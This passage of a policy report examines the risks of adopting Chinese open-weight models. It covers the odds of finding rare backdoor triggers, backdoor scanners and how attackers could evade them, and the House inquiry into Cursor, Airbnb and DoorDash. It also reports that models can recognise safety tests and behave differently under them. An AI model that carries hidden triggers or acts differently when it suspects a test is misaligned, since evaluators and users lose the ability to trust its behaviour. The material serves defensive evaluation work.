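Evaluations of the kind CAISI runs send a model many prompts and score the answers. Suppose that a trigger occurs in one in 100,000 of the prompts a tester might send. The chance that one random prompt misses it is 0.99999, and the chance that 10,000 of them all miss it is

0.99999^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

If a backdoor's trigger appears in one of every 100,000 random prompts, a tester who sends 10,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% would take about 300,000 prompts. An attacker would presumably choose a far rarer trigger, and then no realistic number of random prompts would be likely to find it.

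The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises the bad behaviour on sight, which is reasonable if the model produces gibberish. But a single triggered answer can't show an effect like the one in R1, because R1 also writes insecure code without the trigger. A tester would need roughly 400 answers with the word and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in insecure answers from 19% to 27%.

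Finding a trigger is much more efficient when testers can guess what it might be. CrowdStrike found its effect because it suspected that political words might matter and put them in the prompts. But a deliberate trigger may have nothing to do with politics. Qin, Hua and colleagues point out that defenders can sometimes predict the bad action, such as writing vulnerable code when cues suggest the model is in real use, without knowing which cues will trigger it. They try to work backwards from the action to the trigger.

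### Scanners and their blind spots

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, is the detection tool that best fits an agency's situation. It needs the model's files but no training data, no example of the trigger and no further training. It can't check a model that is available only through a programming interface, so it works on open-weight models such as R1 but not on GPT-5.

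The scanner relies on the fact that models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue from there. It does this 510 times with different settings, then searches the output for recurring strings. It puts these candidates in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, whether its output becomes much more predictable, and whether its answers differ sharply from its usual ones. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes what the model does.

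| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that produces one fixed sentence | 41 | 36 detected (88%) |
| Backdoor that produces insecure code | 6 | 5 detected |
| No backdoor | 13 | No false alarms |

These are good results for a method that starts with little information, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it beat two rival detectors. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have a more than 5% chance of clearing all 13. The researchers also made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, and the largest had 14 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1.

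The tests are also easier than real life because the scanner checks whether a candidate changes the model's behaviour by scoring that behaviour, and the researchers built scores for only two kinds, fixed sentences and insecure code. Detecting a model that leaked documents after its trigger would require a different score, so somebody would have to think of that possibility beforehand.

Microsoft says that the scanner may miss some types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner is particularly weak against triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, with no fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it.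 The experiment didn't reproduce the scanner's special prompting, but it suggests that a model's output may not reveal a trigger that isn't a particular string of words.

Other methods examine a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that read this activity as the model runs. The probes detected when sleeper agents built for research were about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Such a probe might be more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting it beforehand, since it has something to detect only when the trigger appears. An attacker who knew about the probe could also train the backdoor to evade it.

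*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding part of a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights, and in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The models were tiny by current standards, at around 360 million parameters. When Khilar trained backdoors specifically to defeat the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although traces of it remained in the weights.

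Hughes, Xing and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*. They built a few hundred backdoored models and gave the defender the generous advantage of knowing what the attacker wanted the model to do. Testing candidate words one by one turned up single-word triggers in most of the models, but many other words also got past the refusals, so the planted trigger was hard to distinguish from them. Two methods that build up a prompt step by step never recovered the planted trigger and found ordinary jailbreaks instead. A third method, which measures how sharply each word disturbs the weights involved in refusing, recovered it 42% of the time.

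Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim can't succeed, because models are full of harmless conditional behaviour. For example, a model told to respond in Spanish will do so, which is mechanically much like a backdoor. This general claim seems too strong, since Microsoft's scanner found triggers without information about the attacker's aim. But that scanner looked for a few recognisable kinds of behaviour, and widening the search would probably bring more false alarms from the harmless behaviour Hughes and colleagues describe.

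### No public finding so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a major open-weight model from a Chinese or American developer. The known backdoored models come from researchers and are openly labelled. They include Gaperon and a version of Meta's Llama 2 that anyone can download from Hugging Face. The Llama 2 example shows that the original developer's nationality does little to protect a user who downloads an altered copy.

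Researchers have found political training in Chinese models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a way to compare the internals of two different models and identify what only one of them has. The researchers used it to find a feature in DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 associated with alignment with the Chinese government, and tested how strengthening or weakening that feature changed the models' answers. The method is promising for finding backdoors because it doesn't require guessing the trigger first. However, this feature affects answers to plain questions about Tiananmen Square, so it is far easier to find than a backdoor that stays inactive until a rare phrase appears.

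The lack of a public finding is some evidence that R1 and Qwen have no crude backdoor that triggers often. Thousands of people have examined these models, retrained them and built products on them, and such a backdoor would probably have been discovered and reported. It is much weaker evidence against a carefully hidden backdoor. Published detectors have mostly been shown to work on small models with simple triggers, an attacker with a valuable backdoor would use it sparingly, and an intelligence agency that discovered one might not disclose it.

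None of this is evidence that a backdoor exists. The lack of evidence doesn't rule one out, because a model with a well-hidden backdoor would look the same as a clean one. This applies to Llama and gpt-oss as well as Qwen and Kimi.

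## Products built on Chinese models: Cursor's Composer 2 and the House investigation

An agency worried about what a developer may have hidden in a model's weights first has to know whose weights it is using. On 19 March 2026, Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the popular coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2. Anysphere said it had trained Composer 2 further from "a base model" but didn't name it, so customers didn't know that the base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing.

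### How the base model became public

Composer 2's base model stayed secret for only a few hours. According to a letter that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) later sent to Anysphere, an independent developer found an internal label pointing to Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's network traffic. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees who examined the model. If the committee's account is right, Anysphere could have kept the secret longer by changing the label.

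Anysphere then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Moonshot congratulated the Cursor team in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". So Anysphere had permission to use the model but was at fault for not telling its customers.

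Lee Robinson, an Anysphere vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final Composer 2 model went into Moonshot's base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). By that account, Anysphere used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot had. The Decoder instead reports his figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", which is only the first and usually longest stage of training.

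Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Anysphere first trained it further on a large dataset that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted many coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and training strengthened whatever worked. This second stage adjusted all of the model's roughly one trillion parameters. The team had chosen the base model by comparing how well candidates predicted Anysphere's own code, how much they knew about coding, how well they tracked a program's state and how efficiently they ran. The report doesn't list security or the developer's country among these criteria.

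### Which senses of origin make it Chinese

| Sense of origin | Composer 2 |
|---|---|
| Headquarters | American |
| Jurisdiction | American for Anysphere; China can give orders to Moonshot |
| Servers | Run by an American company, Fireworks AI |
| Source of the weights | Mixed: Moonshot trained the base, and Anysphere changed it and supplies the result |
| Ancestry | Chinese |

Only ancestry makes Composer 2 clearly Chinese. The Homeland Security order doesn't cover it, because that order concerns DeepSeek.

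One might try to settle such mixed cases by the share of the training that took place in China. Anysphere's next model shows why this works badly. Composer 2.5 came out in May and also starts from Kimi K2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes. A newsletter, handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, reports that Anysphere's own training made up 85% of its total computing power. If Moonshot's training used an amount B, and both companies' figures count the same things, then

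Composer 2: total = B / 0.25 = 4B, of which Anysphere's share is 3B

Composer 2.5: total = B / 0.15 ≈ 6.7B, of which Anysphere's share is about 5.7B.

A rule that classified a model as Chinese when at least 20% of its training was Chinese would cover Composer 2 but not Composer 2.5, although both started from the same Chinese model. The rule would also be a poor guide to hidden risks, because the backdoors in Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiments survived further training. Even extensive American training may not remove a flaw in the original model. Anysphere's training probably matters more than the original Chinese training for ordinary behaviour, such as how well the model writes code.

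### What the House committees asked

On 29 April 2026 two Republican House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Moolenaar introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. The chairmen wrote to Anysphere and to Airbnb, whose chief executive had said he relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap".

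The chairmen asked Anysphere which other models it had considered, what its staff had said about whether to disclose the base model, and where every server that handled customers' code was located. They also asked for the results of any tests for backdoors, or the reasons for not running any. These are sensible questions about a tool that may read a customer's entire codebase, including the parts that control logins and encryption. More than half of the Fortune 500 had adopted Cursor, according to the letter. They also asked what Anysphere had done to verify that its base models contained no backdoors, though no existing test can establish that a model has none.

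Their letter to Airbnb, which the House Homeland Security Committee also published, is weaker. Its evidence on safety is CAISI's and Cisco's jailbreak results and CrowdStrike's study of insecure code, all of which concern DeepSeek's R1. The chairmen then argue that Qwen must have "identical structural vulnerabilities" because it is subject to the same Chinese content rules. That doesn't follow, because Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is subject to those rules too and resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried. Airbnb could have settled the matter by testing its own copy of Qwen, and the chairmen did ask whether it had.

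The chairmen had become more careful by the time they wrote to DoorDash, the food delivery company, on 31 July. DoorDash had said on 6 July that an internal code-review system sent its harder tasks to an American model and its easier ones to Kimi K2.6. DoorDash reported that this system performed better and cost less than the previous one, which used two Anthropic models. In the letter, the House Homeland Security Committee acknowledged that running open weights on infrastructure the user selects may reduce some risks to data, and that evidence of improper distillation would not by itself show that a model contained malicious code or compromised weights.

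The chairmen asked DoorDash for a list of every Chinese model it had evaluated or used since January 2025. For each model, they wanted to know the exact version, any compression or other changes, where DoorDash had got it and where it ran, and the digital fingerprint used to check the file. They also listed types of testing, including tests for behaviour that depends on a trigger. If DoorDash had skipped a test, it had to say whether it thought the test irrelevant, had relied on someone else's results, had accepted the risk or had dealt with it in another way. An agency could ask any supplier the same questions, whichever country its models came from.

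### What the companies answered

The chairmen published their findings on 20 November as "Beijing's AI Playbook", a 50-page report with a classified annex. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the companies' answers.

Airbnb said it ran customised versions of Qwen on a service provider's servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or tested models from six or more Chinese developers, and the company had put 25 Chinese model families to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. That is a small sum for a company of its size, so the figure shows the variety of Chinese models it used more than its dependence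 on them.

The committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). This removes much of the worry about data in the April letter to Airbnb, which concerned models accessed through a developer's API.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. That is reassuring about foreign control, but it also means that nobody can measure the use of these models by tracking payments. The chairmen's first finding is that such use is widespread and hard to track. They report that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading public library. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one company may download a file a hundred times while another builds a product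 from a single download.

In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compare the use of Chinese models to the use of Huawei equipment. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash's answers only partly support the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most other uses to different models almost immediately. Switching models is usually much easier than replacing radio equipment on towers. The chairmen have a stronger point about the difficulty of finding the models, because a company can adapt and rename a model and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin, as with Composer 2.

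They also warn that low prices may not last. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company would keep the copies it had already downloaded but might not get the next version.

### Finding 5 and what ordinary tests miss

The chairmen's fifth finding, the most relevant to government testing, is that Chinese models are becoming riskier as they become more capable, and that their behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny describes two main pieces of evidence for this.

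The first is research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This supports the claim because an ordinary coding test would not normally mention subjects such as Tibet. The research is probably CrowdStrike's, in which case the support is weak because the effect was small and an independent attempt to reproduce it failed.

The second is evidence from NIST and an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Somebody also cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Both facts are serious, but they support the other half of the finding. Evaluators measured the hacking skill with fairly ordinary tests, so evaluations do detect it. Anyone can strip the refusals from an American open-weight model too.

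There is better evidence that tests can mislead. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found several Chinese models that could recognise a safety test and change their behaviour. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of this awareness. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass an evaluation and then behave differently in real use. However, O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing group Apollo Research have shown that frontier models in general can reliably tell tests from real use.

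Finding 5 is therefore correct that ordinary evaluations can miss problems, and the previous section's arithmetic on rare triggers supports this more strongly. But the published evidence doesn't show that evaluations miss more problems in Chinese models than in American ones. The case for treating the two differently has to rest on the developer's exposure to the Chinese state, and the classified annex might contain evidence about that exposure.

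### The recommendations and a different diagnosis

The chairmen make twelve recommendations, including an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials (a list of the components in a product), and systematic government evaluation of Chinese models. They would also keep Chinese-developed models out of government systems, federal contract work and the high-risk parts of critical infrastructure, and would allow waivers for federal use only in narrow circumstances.

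The federal ban would go further than Moolenaar's own bill, which only requires agencies to "review and consider" listed AI for exclusion. The ban would also depend on the recommendations about records. If "Chinese-developed" includes derivatives, a contractor whose programmers use Cursor needs to know which model Composer 2 is built on. If the term excludes them, a supplier can avoid the ban by fine-tuning a Chinese model and renaming it.

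Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, praised the report for explaining the risk of leaving the market for cheap open models to China. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. But price wasn't the only reason to pick an open model. The Decoder points out that Anysphere had a strategic reason to build its own model, because it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic while depending on theirs.

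In a letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published in August, senators argued that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to American models gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open weights. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's best models is an obvious example, since no one could withdraw a downloaded copy of Qwen. The senators' letter and the chairmen's report can both be right. The House Select Committee on China said in its announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), that it had also examined whether American companies were being forced to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

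### The industry's defence of open weights

The chairmen's letter to DoorDash came a week after a public statement from much of the American technology industry. The statement, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and argues that open weights increase competition, let customers keep control of their data and help defenders find vulnerabilities. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the statement on social media to oppose a possible ban, according to Fortune (2026). Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, another coding company that signed, told Fortune that a ban would set an awful precedent.

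The July statement defends open weights in general, so it doesn't answer whether a federal agency should run Kimi. It doesn't mention China or distinguish between foreign control of a model and domestic hosting of public weights. The Little Tech Association proposed that distinction in its separate letter, described in the first section.

Many of the signatories have money at stake. Fireworks AI sells the hosting that Composer 2 depends on, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, and DoorDash saves money by using Kimi. CrowdStrike also signed, although the chairmen cite its research as evidence against Chinese models. Airbnb and Anysphere did not sign. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, and the signatories admit, against their own interests, that modified versions of open models are "difficult to trace or reverse", which is the chairmen's main reason for wanting better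 records.

In February, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of copying their models through distillation, OpenAI in a memo to Moolenaar's committee and Anthropic in a public post. According to the summary of these accusations in the chairmen's letter to Anysphere, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with American models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

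OpenAI added its name to the July statement after it was published, but Anthropic didn't sign. On 27 July Anthropic published its own position, which called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" but said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The two positions partly overlap, because the statement also condemns unlawful copying, though it defends distillation as a common technique. Both companies sell access to closed models and lose business when a rival offers a cheap imitation.

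The dispute shows that companies using Chinese weights face a risk that has little to do with how the models behave. Woodward and Rogoyski call open weights a more politically exposed safeguard than people commonly assume. Congress can make it illegal to use the weights in a federal contract, even though nobody can take back a downloaded copy.

### How to check a model's ancestry

An agency that doubts a supplier's account could test the model itself. File fingerprints identify only exact copies, so the tester has to look for a resemblance.

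If the tester has both sets of weights, the resemblance is usually obvious. One measure is the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights,

cos(θ, θ′) = Σ θᵢθ′ᵢ / (‖θ‖ ‖θ′‖),

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the list. It equals 1 for identical models. For two unrelated lists of n numbers scattered around zero, it is typically about 1/√n, or 0.0001 for a layer with 100 million weights. Now suppose that a company's further training adds an adjustment Δ half as large as the original weights and unrelated to them. The similarity is then 1/√(1 + 0.25), or about 0.89. Even if Δ were as large as the original weights, it would be about 0.71, so a company can't easily hide a model's ancestry through training alone.

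A company can hide that its model derives from another by reordering the network's internal units, which doesn't change the model's answers. The two models' weights then no longer line up, and a direct comparison of the weights shows almost no similarity. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed tests that allow for this. Their basic method correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models. A second method matches units by their activity and still works after someone reorders the units or retrains individual layers from scratch, but it doesn't provide the exact error rates of the first.

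Neither method would have helped Cursor's customers, because Anysphere doesn't publish Composer 2's weights. A government could require a supplier to give a tester access to the weights. Without that access, the tester can only observe how the model behaves.

One clue to a model's origin is its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces. Each developer's tokenizer divides unusual words and Chinese characters in its own way, and replacing it requires retraining part of the model, so derivatives tend to keep the original. A matching tokenizer isn't proof, because a developer can borrow another's tokenizer and train a new model from scratch.

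The tester can also compare the models' answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave pairs of models the same prompts and checked whether they agreed more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of those flagged as derivatives were derivatives, and the test found 80 to 90% of all true derivatives. A supplier concealing its base model would therefore have at least a one-in-ten chance of passing. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, less than half a percent of Kimi K2.5's size, and few had undergone as much further training as Composer 2.

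### Distillation and borrowed behaviour

Tests that compare answers can also be misleading because a model that has learned from another's answers may resemble it without sharing any weights. US officials say that learning from another model's answers is common among the leading Chinese models.

The September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies said the companies had used "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies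 Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

In July, the White House's science adviser had claimed more specifically that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. If so, some of Kimi K3's behavior, perhaps including how it plans a program or declines a request, comes from a model made in San Francisco. Chinese models have also influenced American ones, since Nvidia trained some of its models partly on their answers.

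This creates some tension in the chairmen's case. Their third finding is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, yet they warn in their foreword that a company that adopts a Chinese model also brings in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". Both can be true of the same model, which might have learned its coding from Claude and its answers about Taiwan from Moonshot. But then a buyer can't tell from the label "Chinese" where each behaviour came from. Distillation also doesn't reliably copy the teacher model's safeguards. Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers to coding questions without collecting any of its refusals.

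Moonshot was among the companies accused in February of using American models to train their own, a month after it released Kimi K2.5. In building Composer 2, Cursor, an American company, may therefore have retrained Chinese weights that had already learned from American models.

A bill of materials could record a model's origins if it listed the source of the weights separately from the model's teachers, meaning the models whose answers it was trained on. For Composer 2, it would name Kimi K2.5 as the base and include the fingerprint of the file Anysphere started from. It would also describe Anysphere's two stages of training, name any teachers Anysphere used, and list Fireworks AI as the host. Moonshot's own teachers would have to be marked "unknown" or "disputed", because Moonshot has no reason to disclose them and the list depends on companies reporting honestly. Ancestry tests could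 check the entry for the base, where the methods are strongest. With that entry alone, Cursor's customers would have known on 19 March that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, instead of learning it from a label in Cursor's network traffic.

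## Taiwan's tests and Singapore's adoption of Chinese models

AI Singapore, a national research programme, built Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a language model for Southeast Asia, on Alibaba's Qwen. Its name includes that of its Chinese base model, whereas Anysphere did not mention Composer 2's Chinese base model when announcing that product. Alibaba announced Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 on 24 November 2025. Eight days earlier, Taiwan's top intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, had warned the public about five Chinese AI apps, of which Alibaba's had the most security violations. The bureau had inspected apps that send data to their developers, whereas AI Singapore had retrained published weights.

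### What Taiwan's intelligence agency found

The bureau worked with two criminal investigation agencies to test DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. According to Taipei Times (2025), it checked the apps against a mobile security standard from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, using 15 indicators in five categories: collection of personal data, excessive permissions, transmission and sharing of data, extraction of system information, and access to biometric data. Tongyi violated 11 indicators, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight. All five apps asked for the user's location, collected screenshots and device details, and forced users to accept unreasonable privacy terms.

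DeepSeek, which Taiwan had barred from government devices in early 2025, therefore had the best result of the five. A simple count treats every violation as equally serious, so the difference between eight and 11 doesn't mean much. The bureau also inspected only Chinese apps, so its results don't show whether they collect more data than apps such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The bureau's main argument rests on Chinese laws that require companies to give user data to the authorities, so it doesn't depend on that comparison.

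The bureau evaluated the generated content using ten indicators from Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) reports that all five apps generated the statements "Taiwan is not a country" and "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China". Their answers also matched Beijing's position on the South China Sea and avoided words such as "democracy" and "human rights". The press reports quote answers but give no rates, so these results can't be compared with CAISI's alignment scores.

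The most alarming finding may partly reflect translation. English-language reports said the models could "launch remote code execution", which means running an attacker's commands on somebody else's machine. A United Daily News article, reprinted in the Forestry and Nature Conservation Agency Taitung Branch's *公務機密資訊安全維護* (2026), instead describes models that could, in certain circumstances, generate attack commands and exploit flaws in code. Many capable models will write attack code if asked, which is much less worrying for the user than an app that attacks the phone it runs on.

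| Finding | Where the problem lies | Does it affect a self-hosted copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Location requests, screenshots, device data, privacy terms | App and service | No |
| Beijing's official line and avoided words | Weights, perhaps also filters on the servers | Probably |
| Inflammatory or defamatory text | Weights | Probably |
| Attack commands and exploit code | Weights | Probably |

The table uses "probably" because the bureau tested the apps and couldn't separate the model's own behavior from the effects of any filters the developers run. For R1, at least, the censorship persists when the model is run locally.

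The bureau advised the public not to download Chinese-made apps that pose security risks. This advice follows from the first row of the table and doesn't cover the weights. The bureau also cited warnings and bans in the United States, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The Hacker News' *Taiwan NSB Alerts Public on Data Risks* (2025) reports that in mid-2025 one of Germany's data protection authorities urged Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's chatbot app. In early 2025, Britain was still assessing the chatbot's risks to national security, according to its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited in Taipei Times' *Government agencies banned from using DeepSeek, digital ministry says*.

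### Local copies in Taiwan

Another Taiwanese body, the National Institute of Cyber Security, did test downloaded weights. Its *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告* describes running 500 of the institute's own jailbreak prompts against an offline DeepSeek model, which resisted several types of attack poorly. The institute also found political self-censorship. It considered the downloaded version less secure than the online one because DeepSeek seemed to offer nothing like Llama Guard, Meta's companion model for screening requests and answers. It told companies not to adopt the model and research users to add their own protection.

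The jailbreak results are useful, but some of the institute's other reasons don't apply to an offline model. It mentions that the Chinese government can obtain data from servers and that updates might bring higher prices, but neither affects a downloaded copy. Users can also fix the missing filter by putting Llama Guard or a similar tool in front of DeepSeek. The institute's best argument is probably that other open models would soon be available, so a buyer would lose little by waiting.

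Taiwanese agencies may not make that choice for themselves. Focus Taiwan reported on 16 November that the public sector had not banned the four apps other than DeepSeek. But the United Daily News article cites the digital ministry and the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China, as saying that cabinet rules bar agencies from all Chinese-brand information technology, and that the ban on AI services such as DeepSeek covers cloud services, apps and local downloads. The Taipei Times (2025) later reported that the deputy digital minister, Isabel Hou, told legislators on 20 November that the prohibition applied to Chinese-developed AI applications in all government agencies. The ministry's version is more believable, because a general rule against Chinese brands would cover each app without naming it.

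The general rule dates from 2019 and also covers public schools and state-owned enterprises, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*. Its stated purpose is to keep internal government information from leaking, and a model on an isolated server doesn't pose that risk. In February 2025, Premier Cho Jung-tai gave further reasons that do apply to weights, including ideological censorship and biased training data. He also allowed public universities and research institutions to use DeepSeek with approval, according to Taipei Times (2025).

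Private use remained legal after the inspection. Hou called a wider ban "an option to be considered within the scope of legal authority". In May 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs tested four more Chinese apps on 15 items, including the map service Amap and the video platform Bilibili. It also reminded public bodies that they may not install these apps. Taiwan was still testing apps individually, although whether agencies could use an app depended on its brand.

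### Why AI Singapore built on Qwen

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network), which AI Singapore started in 2023, is part of a S$70 million national programme. *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025), a speech by a Singaporean minister, describes it as a base model that understands the region and "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards". AI Singapore can therefore add the regional training itself and let a large company pay for the general training.

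The numbers show how much it saves. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025), the programme continued that training on about 100 billion tokens in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Filipino, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, then fine-tuned the model on about eight million questions and answers. The additional text amounts to

100 billion / 36 trillion ≈ 0.28%

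of what Alibaba had used, a far smaller share than Anysphere's in Composer 2. Even a small amount of late training can change a model's behaviour a good deal, especially in languages that were rare in the original data, but most of what Qwen-SEA-LION knows must come from Alibaba.

AI Singapore uses Alibaba's Qwen alongside other base models, though TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) makes the decision sound like a complete switch. According to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION*, version 3 was built on both Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. AI Singapore had also already released a version 4 based on Gemma 3. Its official list of models, *SEA-LION v4*, includes versions built on Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, a Swiss model. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* calls this a "multi-architectural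 strategy". A user who objects to Alibaba could choose the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, which is nearly as large as the Qwen one.

The published rankings don't show how much better the Qwen version was, and the gain could be small. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM* (2025) reports that it ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* puts the Gemma 3 version fourth of 55 models on the same leaderboard, and first for Tamil and Filipino, but that list may include larger or closed models. AI Singapore also maintains SEA-HELM and evaluated its own model on it.

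The programme published a 4-bit copy that runs on a laptop and loses less than 0.3% in performance on average, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT-4BIT* (2025). This helps the many users in the region who can't afford servers. But the figure measures performance on language tasks, so it wouldn't show a change in political answers like the one in the compressed R1 1776.

AI Singapore warns on the model's page that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves safety training to whoever uses it. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the page for the May 2026 version, repeats the warning and adds that AI Singapore did not test the model against adversarial prompts. The evaluations on that page cover skills such as translation, summarising, cultural knowledge and following instructions, but not hijacking, backdoors or political slant. AI Singapore separately offers SEA-Guard,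 a family of moderation models of the kind that Taiwan's institute found missing from DeepSeek. Such a filter can catch a harmful answer, but it is unlikely to catch a polite, fluent answer that gives Beijing's view of a border dispute.

### More Qwen in 2026

AI Singapore kept using Qwen in 2026. Team member Montalan (2026) announced the 20 May release of SEA-LION version 4.5, which was built on two base models, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. This time the Gemma model was very small, so users who wanted a new SEA-LION model of the earlier size without Chinese weights no longer had that option.

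The training had changed too. AI Singapore made the Qwen version of 4.5 by distilling a much larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, and merging the weights of different versions. It used "logit" distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and not only from the text the teacher writes. The usual method is to minimise

Σ p_teacher(t) × log(p_teacher(t) / p_student(t)),

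where the sum runs over all tokens t that could come next. The result is zero only when student and teacher agree completely. The student therefore also picks up how strongly the teacher prefers one wording to another. In November 2025 the model had Chinese weights and regional training data, and by May 2026 it had a Chinese teacher as well. Whether any political habits came along depends partly on the prompts, which AI Singapore took from its own regional dataset.

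*AI Singapore*, an entry in LLM Reference's model directory, lists a version 5 of SEA-LION from 18 November 2026, with three models based on Qwen and one, apparently the smallest, on Nvidia's Nemotron. If the listing is correct, Qwen has become SEA-LION's main base.

### Why the two governments chose differently

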